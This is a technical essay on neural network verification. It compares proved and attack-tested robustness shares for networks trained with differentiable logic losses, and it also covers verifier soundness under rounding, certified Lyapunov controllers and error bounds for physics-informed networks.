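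Interval arithmetic bounds the output with the least computation, recording only the lowest and highest value of each unit. ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. The upper limit of 2 is correct but exceeds 1.5, so it doesn't prove the property. The output could reach 2 only if ReLU(x + 1) = 2, which requires x = 1, and ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it doesn't track that both units depend on the same x.

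Linear bounds keep track of x. Since x + 1 is never negative in this region, ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. ReLU(x) is never less than x, so

$$f(x) \le (x+1) - x = 1$$

which proves the property. The proof depends on choosing a good line, though. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(x), and it gives the limit

$$f(x) \le x + 1 - \alpha x \le 2 - \alpha$$

With α = 0 the limit is 2 again, and the proof succeeds only if α is at least 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for better bounds of this type, according to its developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In a larger network, even the best lines usually leave some slack at each ReLU, which can add up from layer to layer.

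### Splitting into cases

A complete verifier can remove the slack by splitting a ReLU into its two cases. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and f(x) = 1. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which is at most 1. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether a violation exists.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou combines the two methods. It computes linear bounds, splits a ReLU, and recomputes the bounds with the extra information. Tighter bounds can settle a case outright. They can also fix the sign of the inputs to other ReLUs, which then need no splitting.

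The ReLUs that matter are those whose input can be either positive or negative within the region. For a unit in the first layer with weights w and bias b, the input to the ReLU varies by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Its sign is therefore unfixed only if

$$|w \cdot \hat x + b| < \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

Suppose the absolute values of a ReLU's input weights add up to 2, and its input is 0.3 for the original picture. At ε = 0.1 the input stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so the ReLU is always active. At ε = 0.2 the input can range from −0.1 to 0.7, and the verifier may have to split the ReLU into active and inactive cases.

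The networks in the QLL study are small but have hundreds of ReLUs. If the first convolution moves two pixels at a time, it alone has 676 or 784, depending on how it treats the edges of the picture. Forty unfixed ReLUs would allow about a trillion on/off combinations, which would take 35 years to check at a thousand a second. But one good bound can rule out billions of combinations at once, so verification time varies greatly from image to image.

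That time depends partly on how an engineer writes the network down. One set of cases in the 2025 competition came from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs have unfixed signs. In the one-input example, ReLU(x + 1) could become 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The two expressions are equal for every x in the region, but the first has one ReLU with a fixed sign and the second has two with unfixed signs. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but proving it may take much longer.

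A verifier can also split the input region. For a piece [a, b] to the right of zero, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1 + (b − a), so the three pieces [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] are enough to prove the example. This works well with few inputs. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits the input ranges if there are ten or fewer inputs, and ReLUs otherwise.

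### Limits on the true share

Even when the verifier leaves some images undecided, the share of images for which the property holds is at least V, the proved share, and at most V + U, where U is the undecided share.

The table applies this to the QLL study. The last column is the undecided share divided by the gap, which gives the largest part of the gap that could be due to unfinished proof. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

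| Property and data | Logic | Proved (V) | Proved or undecided (V + U) | Gap | Unfinished proof, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | STL, QLL | 93.4 | 100 | 6.6 | 100 |
| | DL2 | 24.2 | 53.4 | 75.8 | 39 |
| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | STL, QLL | 99.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| | DL2 | 15.2 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 21 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 10.4 | 36.8 | 60.0 | 44 |
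| | Gödel | 0.0 | 0.4 | 94.7 | 0.4 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 62.1 | 19 |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 53 |
| Not-Both, dice | DL2 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 82.4 | 5 |
| Exactly-One, dice | DL2 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 86.8 | 7 |

For STL and QLL on strong classification robustness, the gap consists entirely of unfinished proofs. On MNIST, Marabou proved the property for 93.4 ± 9.4% of the images, left 6.6 ± 9.4% undecided and refuted none. The attack also found no violations in the full test set. At half the training radius, Marabou proved the property for every image it examined.

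The two logics have identical scores on this property because it consists of a single comparison, which both translate into the same loss. The scores therefore do not independently confirm each other. The large standard deviation shows that the undecided images were unevenly spread across the five runs. To produce this mean and standard deviation, at least one run must have left about 17% of its images undecided.

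This property is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that the true class's raw score reach 0.7. Adding the same constant to all ten scores doesn't change the prediction loss, so a network could satisfy the property by raising every score by the same amount, without making its predictions more robust. The result shows that the gap can nearly vanish, but we can infer little from it about how robust the classifier is.

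For DL2 on the same images, a faster verifier could raise the proved share from 24.2% to at most 53.4%. With Gödel logic on classification robustness, it could raise the share from 0% to at most 0.4%.

An attack can lower the upper limit by finding counterexamples for images that the verifier left undecided. For DL2 on classification robustness with MNIST, the upper limit, V + U, is 36.8%, but only 23.1% of images survived the attack that used QLL's loss. If the randomly chosen images that Marabou examined are typical of the test set, the true share is between 10.4% and 23.1%.

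### What would a longer time limit change?

A longer time limit moves images out of the undecided group. The proved share can then only rise and the upper bound on the true share can only fall, so the range between them narrows. It is harder to predict how many of the undecided images would be proved, and the evidence is mixed.

In a July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine artificial problems with a limit of five minutes each. Marabou found a violation in six of them and ran out of time on the other three. They conclude that Marabou finds counterexamples efficiently but struggles to prove true properties. If that carries over to image classifiers, many of the undecided images are safe.

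The results for the DL2 networks for classification robustness on MNIST suggest otherwise. The attack with QLL's loss found violations for 13.7 percentage points more of the images than Marabou did. If the attack and Marabou were run on comparable images, at least half of the 26.4% that Marabou left undecided have a violation.

Flinkow and colleagues used only Marabou, always with a 30-second limit, and reported no rerun that would settle the question. A rerun would be feasible for a single task. If Marabou examined 100 images in each of five runs, as the averages suggest, it left about 146 cases undecided for DL2 on strong classification robustness. Giving each case five more minutes would take at most about 12 hours.

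A second verifier could also help. α,β-CROWN, which can use a graphics processor, won the competition in 2024 and 2025. Marabou came third in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and is not among the tools listed for 2025. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a wider class of properties than some other verifiers. But the competition's file format covers the properties in their study. It describes violations as an "or" of "and"s, which fits Exactly-One because a violation means that, for some pair of opposite faces, the classifier reports both or neither.

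A limit of 30 seconds is short but not unusual. Competition organisers allow six hours for each set of problems, so the time per problem depends on how many there are. In 2025, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems had 20 seconds each. The 186 ACAS Xu problems had 116 seconds each, although some had originally taken days and others had never finished. Under such limits, "undecided" means only that the proof was not completed in the time allowed.

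The share of problems solved in the competition also can't serve as an estimate for ordinary test images, because some problem sets exclude the easy ones. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that a basic linear-bound method could already verify. About 18% of the remaining problems had known violations.

#### Undecided cases and the radius

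The undecided share can rise or fall as the radius grows. For DL2 on strong classification robustness with MNIST, it rose from 3.0% at ε = 0.05 to 29.2% at ε = 0.1. For Gödel logic on classification robustness, it fell from 15.8% at ε = 0.1 to 0.4% at ε = 0.2.

Both changes make sense if the hardest cases are those where the property only just holds or only just fails. In a small region, few ReLU inputs can change sign and the property tends to hold by a wide margin, so the verifier can prove it quickly. In a large region, violations are common and easy to find. In regions between these sizes, the verifier has to search many combinations of signs. A low undecided share can therefore come from choosing a radius at which almost every image fails, so it doesn't by itself show that the verifier is strong.

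### Leaving undecided cases out of the percentage

Some papers divide the number of proofs by the number of decided cases rather than by all cases. Flinkow and colleagues probably did this in their 2025 comparison of differentiable logics. It would have raised the DL2 network's share of cases proved at ε = 0.4 from 14.6% (73 of 500) to 20.5% (73 of 356).

The table shows the effect at each radius where they verified the two networks, again assuming that the published denominators leave out undecided images.

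| Radius | Logic | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Published share | Limits on the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | DL2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 93.0% | 76.8% to 94.2% |
| 0.2 | Fuzzy | 368 | 29 | 103 | 92.7% | 73.6% to 94.2% |
| 0.3 | DL2 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 55.3% | 36.6% to 70.4% |
| 0.3 | Fuzzy | 157 | 144 | 199 | 52.2% | 31.4% to 71.2% |
| 0.4 | DL2 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 20.5% | 14.6% to 43.4% |
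| 0.4 | Fuzzy | 27 | 266 | 207 | 9.2% | 5.4% to 46.8% |

The published share always falls within the limits. It amounts to a guess that the undecided images would split into safe and unsafe in the same proportion as the decided ones. There is no particular reason to expect this, since the undecided images are the hard ones, though it might be roughly right.

Dividing by decided cases can also make the result look worse when the verifier gets more computing time. Suppose a verifier has proved the property for 20 of 100 images after 30 seconds and refuted it for 5. It has then proved 80% of the decided cases. If after ten minutes it has proved 30 and refuted 45, that share falls to 40%, while the share of all images proved rises from 20% to 30%. Publishing the numbers of proved, refuted and undecided images lets readers work out either share.

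### What does a proof cover?

The figures above count every proof as correct, although the SoundnessBench tests found some false ones. A verifier can be wrong because its program has a bug, or because it analyses an idealised network that differs from the real one.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 comes out as 0, because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit of precision than the format has. With the brackets moved, 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) is 1. Each unit in a network adds up hundreds of products, and the order of the additions can differ between processors. A proof about exact arithmetic therefore doesn't strictly apply to the network that runs on a particular machine.

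The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness. A bound that should be 0.0000001 may come out as −0.0000001 and appear to prove a false property. The standard remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the exact value. Tsao and Talbot note that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, does this on an ordinary processor. Its version for graphics processors relies on PyTorch, a software library that gives no control over rounding.

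Tsao and Talbot took their nine test problems from SAT ReLU, a set in the 2025 competition whose correct answers are known in advance. Each network encodes a logical formula, and a violation exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. They switched off the attacks that many verifiers run before attempting a proof. They also tested their own verifier, JET, which rounds safely.

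| Verifier | Processor | Violations found | Correct proofs | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | graphics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | either | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | graphics | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | ordinary | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | either | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Safe rounding was slow in this test. PyRAT's safe version settled one problem in five minutes, and JET settled two. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, but the experiment doesn't rule out an ordinary programming error.

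The problems are also unusually sensitive to small errors. In a SAT ReLU network, a violation requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1, because any value in between makes a second output positive. Each violation is a single point with no margin, so even a tiny error can hide it. An image classifier that violates a property usually does so over a patch of inputs and by more than a rounding error. With attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no wrong answers on the full set of 100 problems in the competition. Three false proofs from α,β-CROWN and two from PyRAT show that the fault exists, but not how often it affects proofs about ordinary networks.

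Tsao and Talbot found a related discrepancy in Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that several verifiers use. For a system of six equations with sines and cosines, three of the six values Gurobi returned lay outside the guaranteed intervals from a solver that rounds safely. The differences were only about 10⁻¹⁴, which would matter almost only for a property that holds or fails by a similarly small margin.

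Gurobi was also involved in a more serious fault in Marabou. According to Brix and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's 2024 competition version had produced false proofs for vision transformers. Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, which reported that no violating input existed, although the organisers expected counterexamples.

Competition scoring discourages such faults by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one. But when verifiers disagree, the organisers accept that a property is false only if one of the tools produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unpenalised if no tool finds one.

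Marabou can produce proof certificates, which are a partial safeguard. For every combination of cases it rules out, it can record a linear equation that the known limits contradict. In the one-input example with x ≥ 0, the equations for the two ReLUs combine to give f(x) = 1, but a violation needs f(x) above 1.5. A separate program can then check each step without repeating the search. As of 2024, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features, and a checker with precise arithmetic was still in development.

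An engineer can also allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property, such as a score of at least 0.701 where 0.7 is enough. The proof then covers the running network if rounding changes its output by less than 0.001, which has to be justified separately.

If some of a verifier's proofs were false, the true share could fall below V. The upper limit would still hold, because it depends only on the refuted images and their counterexamples.

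## Does the same gap appear when no logical loss is used?

The gap also appears without logical losses. Image classifiers trained on attacked pictures can survive a strong attack on more than 90% of test images while a verifier proves almost nothing about them. DL2 and the fuzzy logics differ in that a better attack removed much of their gap. Neural controllers and networks that solve differential equations are also trained at chosen points, but they have only a few inputs, and verifiers can prove much more about them.

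### Image classifiers trained on attacked pictures

Adversarial training still targets classification robustness but uses no formula. It runs PGD to find a changed picture that the network handles badly, then lowers the ordinary prediction loss, cross-entropy, at that picture. This is close to using a logical loss, because QLL's loss for this property at p = 1 is also cross-entropy. Unlike DL2's loss, cross-entropy has a slope even where the property holds, so PGD can search from there.

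In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network this way on three image datasets. They attacked it with AutoAttack and tried to prove the property with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, more than 30 times the limit in the QLL study.

| Pictures | ε | Correct without attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Proved, first 10 pictures |
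|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 |

For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the gap is about 94 points, nearly the same as for Gödel logic in the QLL study. But Marabou refuted the property for almost every image with the Gödel networks, whereas Mao and colleagues attribute their missing proofs to the time limit, so most of their ten digits were undecided. The ten CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 can't all have been undecided, because the attack breaks about 64% of the test set at that radius, and so probably about six of the ten.

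Ten pictures are also a small sample. If MN-BaB could prove the property for 26% of all digits, it would still fail on all ten randomly chosen digits about 5% of the time, so the gap at ε = 0.3 might be 68 percentage points rather than 94. A full run over 10,000 digits could take up to 116 days, which is probably why the experiment stopped at ten.

The undecided digits may or may not be robust, so the adversarially trained network's true share of robust digits could be anywhere from close to zero to 93.83%. The same architecture, trained to lower a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, scored 94.30% under attack, and MN-BaB proved 93.80%. This kind of network can therefore be robust on about 94% of digits, and its size alone doesn't prevent verification. But that result doesn't settle the question for the adversarially trained network, which has different weights.

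AutoAttack gives no obvious reason for suspicion, since it is a much harder test than a search on DL2's flat loss, though Mao and colleagues recall that many early defences were broken by attacks designed specifically against them. Training against stronger attacks doesn't produce proofs either. A refined form of adversarial training called EDAC raised the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that survived attack at 8/255 from 35.93% to 42.48%, but MN-BaB again proved none of the first ten robust.

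The group also looked at why these networks are hard to verify. They sampled 50 changed versions of a picture and counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive. Far fewer switched after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and training on guaranteed bounds reduced the number further, to about a third of EDAC's level on MNIST at ε = 0.1. This difference matters a great deal to a verifier that splits ReLUs, because each ReLU that isn't fixed can double the number of cases. The count is a lower limit, since 50 samples can miss a switch.

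### Controllers that must reach a target state

A neural controller reads the state of a machine, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and chooses a force. To prove that the machine settles at a target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained the controller and V together. If x′ is the state one step after x, their property is

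$$\forall x \in B:\quad V(x) < \rho \;\rightarrow\; \big(V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x' \in B\big)$$

Here B is a box of states, κ sets how fast V must fall, and the level ρ defines the region from which the machine is certain to reach the target. For the verifier, one rewrites the implication as "either V(x) is at least ρ or the conclusion holds". The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) does the same for an oscillator.

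The penalty in this case is in effect a logical loss written by hand. It uses a minimum for the "or" and a weighted sum for the "and", and it is zero wherever the property holds. PGD searched for states with a positive penalty, and training kept every such state that PGD found. α,β-CROWN then proved the property for all five controllers in the paper's list of run times, taking from 33 seconds to 8.9 hours per controller.

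These results don't include directly comparable figures for attack and verification. When a proof failed at one level ρ, the procedure lowered ρ until a proof succeeded, so any gap would appear as a smaller region rather than a lower percentage. Yang and colleagues report the regions they verified but not the largest regions in which PGD found no violation.

The proved region can become very small. The hardest controller steers a simulated quadrotor drone using lidar. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates the volume of its proved region at 6.7 × 10⁻⁹. The box B has a volume of about 0.001, so the region fills roughly 0.0007% of it. B has eight dimensions, so a box 23% as wide as B in each dimension would fill about the same share. Everywhere else in B, the property is true simply because V(x) is at least ρ.

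The penalty as written is also flat in that remainder, so a PGD search from a random state in B would seldom have a gradient to follow, as with DL2. Here, though, a proof then ruled out violations in the region that remained.

PGD found violations when they were common. An older version of the property required V to decrease throughout B, and for the quadrotor PGD could always find a state where V didn't decrease. Such a controller would fail both the attack and verification, so there would be no gap.

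Shi and colleagues argue that training on counterexamples removes violations that are easy to find but doesn't make the verifier's bounds tight, which is why the proofs take so long. Their own lidar-guided quadrotor, which they trained partly on guaranteed bounds, shows that a result can be undecided simply because the verifier hasn't finished. α,β-CROWN ran for 12 hours without deciding the property. When it started from the pieces that training had already divided the box into, it proved the same property for the same network in 0.8 hours. At the end of training, 94.0% of about 20 million pieces had a proof, and none of the other 6% turned out to contain a violation.

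A proof can also cover less than researchers believe. Yang and colleagues found this problem in the code that Wu, Clark and colleagues released with *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023). For an aircraft with six state coordinates, each between −1 and 1, the check was supposed to leave out only a cube around the target, where every coordinate is within 0.1 of zero. Instead, the code left out every state with *any* coordinate that close to zero. It therefore checked only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the region these ranges define and skipped the other 47%. With the region corrected, the code could not finish training a controller for this aircraft.

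### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed neural network takes a position and a time and returns an approximate solution u of a differential equation. Training puts the network into the equation and lowers the square of what is left over, the *residual*, at sampled points. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual is

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

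An exact solution makes this zero everywhere. The natural property is that f² stays below some tolerance at every position and time.

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, compared sampled errors with proven bounds for four equations. They took the largest squared residual among 10,000 random points, then among a million. Their verifier, ∂-CROWN, extends linear bounds to a network's derivatives and gives an upper limit on the squared residual over the whole domain. The true maximum must lie between the largest sampled value and this limit.

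| Equation | Largest of 10⁴ samples | Largest of 10⁶ samples | Proved limit | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

Each row compares values of the same quantity for the same network and region. The cause of the difference varies from row to row.

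For diffusion–sorption, which describes how pollutants spread through groundwater, the difference comes from a real violation. The maximum was 0.0011 across 10,000 samples, but about 19,000 times higher across a million. The proved limit is only 1.2% higher than this second maximum. The bad points probably fill less than 0.03% of the domain, because 10,000 samples would hit a larger area at least 95% of the time.

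The Burgers result is less conclusive. With a tolerance of 0.01, the smaller sample passes but the larger one contains a violation. With a tolerance of 0.05, both samples pass but the proof fails, so the network counts as undecided. The limit of 0.103 is 5.7 times the largest sampled value, and loose bounds could explain the whole gap. For the same network, ∂-CROWN's limit was 13.0 after about three hours and fell to 0.103 with three days of computation. More splitting might lower it further, or might reveal a real peak that the samples missed. The same uncertainty applies to the Schrödinger network, whose limit is about seven times the largest sampled value.

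The Allen–Cahn network has hardly any gap because sampling already found its large residual. As with the dice networks that failed under attack, a small gap doesn't mean that the network is good.

Brute-force sampling is far more effective with two inputs than with images. A million points cover two inputs as densely as a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and taking 100 times as many samples was enough to expose the fault in the diffusion–sorption network. With one input, a proof can have even less advantage over sampling. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) bounds the residual of a small network over 10,000 subintervals of [0, 1] and notes that a dense scan would suggest the same result, but without the guarantee.

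Eiras and colleagues also sampled at random and didn't run gradient ascent from their worst points. A PGD attack might have found higher residuals and narrowed the Burgers gap from below. It wouldn't face the problem that stopped the attacks on DL2, because the squared residual is flat only at its peaks and troughs and where it is zero. The proof is also harder because the property concerns derivatives of the network. Bounding a second derivative is like bounding a deeper network, and each added layer loosens the bound. For the starting condition of Burgers' equation, which needs no derivatives, ∂-CROWN took two minutes to prove a limit of 2.63 × 10⁻⁶, and the largest sampled value was 1.59 × 10⁻⁶.

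Even a tight limit on the residual leaves a further question, since an engineer mainly wants to know how far u is from the true solution. The two can differ widely. The Allen–Cahn network has a squared residual above 10 somewhere in its domain, yet its mean solution error is only 0.0079. To connect them, Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, use inequalities of the form

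$$\|u_{\text{true}} - u\| \le C \cdot (\text{size of the residuals})$$

with an explicit constant C for the heat and wave equations, where the residuals include the error in the starting values. They call the resulting error limits true but often pessimistic, so the inequality adds a second source of looseness to that of the verifier. *Learn and Verify* (2026) points out that in practice people often estimate the quantities in such limits from the training points. The result then looks like a guarantee but rests on the same samples as the loss.

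Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which sampled errors are informative in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*. If the training points fill the domain more and more densely and the errors there shrink to zero, the networks approach the true solution, provided that their slopes stay below a fixed limit and the equation is well behaved. They add a penalty to the training loss for exceeding the slope limit. The theorem describes what happens as the number of points grows to infinity, so it doesn't by itself bound the error of a network trained on a particular set of points.

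## Which changes to training have narrowed the gap?

The gap can narrow either because the verifier proves more or because the attack finds more. On the dice property Exactly-One, Flinkow and colleagues measured a gap of 86.8 points for DL2 and 36.8 for QLL when they attacked each network with its own loss. But QLL raised the proved share only from 3.2% to 14.7%. When they attacked both networks with QLL's loss, the gaps were 30.9 points for DL2 and 35.0 for QLL. The proved share is therefore the better measure of whether a change to training has worked.

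### A loss that keeps its slope

DL2's loss is flat wherever the property holds, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. It also stops the weights from changing. For the property f(x) ≤ 5, one step of gradient descent on the logical loss is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\ell'\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{att}})-5\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_{\text{att}})$$

where η is the step size. If the output at the attacked input is 4.9, DL2 leaves it there because its slope ℓ′ is zero, while softplus and QLL keep lowering it. Suppose it falls to 3. An input that the attack missed can now have an output up to 2 higher without breaking the property. If 3 is the true maximum, a verifier can also overshoot it by 2 and still have a proof.

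A larger margin is not always an improvement, though. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes every margin ten times as large but changes none of its answers, and the verifier's bounds grow by the same factor.

The rule that balanced the two losses in the QLL study made the difference between flat and sloping losses sharper. It set the weight of the logical loss to

$$\lambda = 0.5\,\frac{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\|}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\phi\|}$$

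so the logical term pulls on the weights half as hard as the prediction term, however small its own gradient is. With DL2, it pulls only if at least one attacked input in the batch breaks the property. Otherwise its gradient is zero and the network learns from the labels alone.

The table shows the percentage that Marabou proved at the training radius. For clothing and footwear and for Not-Both, Flinkow and colleagues tried four values each of STL's setting ν and QLL's setting p, and the table gives the best result for each.

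| Property and data | DL2 proved | STL proved | QLL proved | QLL networks under attack | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 99.4 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 67.7 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| Not-Both, dice | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 82.4 ± 18.9 | 82.9 ± 7.2 | 98.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
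| Exactly-One, dice | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 51.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |

QLL had its clearest success on clothing and footwear. With p = 1, the gap was 2 points, compared with 69 for DL2, and Marabou refuted the property for only 0.6% of the images. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results overstates QLL's success a little, but the other three also reached 87.2% to 90.4%. QLL reduced prediction accuracy by 3 points.

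On classification robustness for MNIST, QLL's results varied widely between runs. Its lead over DL2 is 35.6 points, about two and a half times the standard error with five runs each, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. There is no sign that the remaining gap of 21.7 points between attack survival and verification comes from violations the attack missed. The attack broke 32.3% of the images, more than the 24.0% that Marabou refuted, and Marabou left 30.0% undecided. On Fashion-MNIST, Marabou proved the same property for 23.2 ± 9.6% of images with QLL and for none with DL2 or STL.

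For Not-Both, the proved share was between 69.7% and 82.9% across all settings of STL and QLL, with no clear loss of accuracy. Most of the remaining gap consists of real violations. With QLL at p = 2, Marabou refuted the property for 15.9% of the images and left 1.2% undecided, while the attack found violations for only 1.2%.

Exactly-One remained hard for every loss in the study, but an engineer could guarantee it without a logical loss. The network could produce one number for each pair of opposite faces and report one face if the number is positive and the other if it isn't, so it could never report both or neither. In their framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues cite several methods that build constraints into the network on this principle. This approach doesn't work for classification robustness, because the last layer would need the true class to enforce the constraint.

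#### A softplus loss on the dice

In March 2026, Flinkow and Monahan presented unfinished work on a logic that uses softplus for comparisons and smooth versions of "and" and "or". They trained a dice classifier never to report opposite faces together and ran a verifier on it at three radii. The table gives the number of images, out of 68, for which the verifier proved the property.

| Training | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Prediction accuracy |
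|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14 | 0 | 0 | 85.8% |
| DL2 | 35 | 11 | 1 | 82.6% |
| Softplus logic | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78.9% |

At the largest radius, the verifier proved the property for 91.2% of images with the softplus network and 1.5% with the DL2 network. It timed out on five of the softplus network's other six images, so it refuted the property for the sixth. The attack had found no violation for any image, so it missed this violation unless it ran at a smaller radius.

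The softplus network is considerably less accurate than the baseline. The percentages are consistent with scoring six faces separately for each image, which gives 408 answers. If so, the baseline made 58 mistakes and the softplus network made 86. Accuracy matters here because a useless classifier can satisfy this property. A classifier that reports no faces never reports two opposite ones, and it gets half the answers right because every image shows three of the six faces. The slides give one figure for each network and don't show how much results vary over repeated runs.

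#### Which part of the loss makes the difference?

Unlike DL2, QLL has a loss that can go below zero and whose slope never vanishes, and it uses smooth approximations of a maximum for "and" and a minimum for "or". Flinkow and colleagues tried to isolate the effects of these differences, but they say their experiments were inconclusive.

Strong classification robustness comes closest to isolating how each logic treats a single comparison, because the property contains no "and" or "or". STL and QLL far outperformed DL2 on it, so that treatment matters. But DL2's max(0, a − b) both limits the loss's range and flattens its slope, so the test can't show which of the two causes the worse results.

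The results for fuzzy logics don't show whether the choice of connectives matters either. Gödel logic uses an exact minimum and maximum, Yager logic approximates them and product logic does neither, yet all three performed about equally badly. In all three, the value of a comparison stays constant once the comparison holds, which may hide any difference between the connectives.

STL and QLL both give a ≤ b the value a − b, so their different results on clothing and footwear, 28.4% for STL and 97.4% for QLL, must come from how they join comparisons. A loss that keeps its slope is therefore not enough by itself. STL did no better than DL2 on this property, although it matched QLL on Not-Both.

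Flinkow and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that QLL benefits because its connectives approach the exact maximum and minimum as p grows. On clothing and footwear, the softest setting, p = 1, did best at 97.4%, while p = 10 reached 88.0%. On Not-Both, the proved share had no consistent trend as p rose.

The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary adversarial training, since its baseline used no adversarial examples. For classification robustness, QLL's loss at p = 5 equals one fifth of the cross-entropy computed after multiplying the network's scores by five. Training with it is therefore very close to adversarial training, a much older method. The 46.0% result on MNIST may show only that cross-entropy at attacked inputs works better than DL2's loss. The result for the clothing and footwear property is better evidence for the logic, because standard adversarial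 training doesn't target that property.

### Verifying a smaller region than the network trained on

A proof for a region also covers every smaller region inside it, so the share of inputs that truly satisfy a property cannot fall as the radius shrinks. In the MNIST comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, the property was proved for the DL2 network on 14.6% of all 500 images at ε = 0.4, the radius used in training, and on 76.8% at ε = 0.2.

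The claim at ε = 0.2 is much weaker, because a white stroke keeps a contrast of at least 0.6 with a black background, compared with at least 0.2 at ε = 0.4.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the radius the application requires. If it requires 0.4, the 76.8% is irrelevant. If it requires 0.2, training at 0.4 adds a safety margin, and it clearly helped, since Marabou proved the property at 0.2 for only 3 images with the baseline. However, prediction accuracy fell from 96.50% to 93.07% with DL2 and to 94.87% with the fuzzy logic. The experiment had no network trained at 0.2, so it doesn't show whether training at twice the required radius is better than training at the required one.

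The QLL study reports similar results for more properties. The table shows the percentage proved at half the training radius, with the percentage at the full radius in brackets. The QLL settings are the same as in the earlier table.

| Property and data | Baseline | DL2 | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 66.6 (2.0) | 95.6 (24.2) | 100.0 (93.4) |
| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 41.0 (0.0) | 85.0 (15.2) | 100.0 (99.0) |
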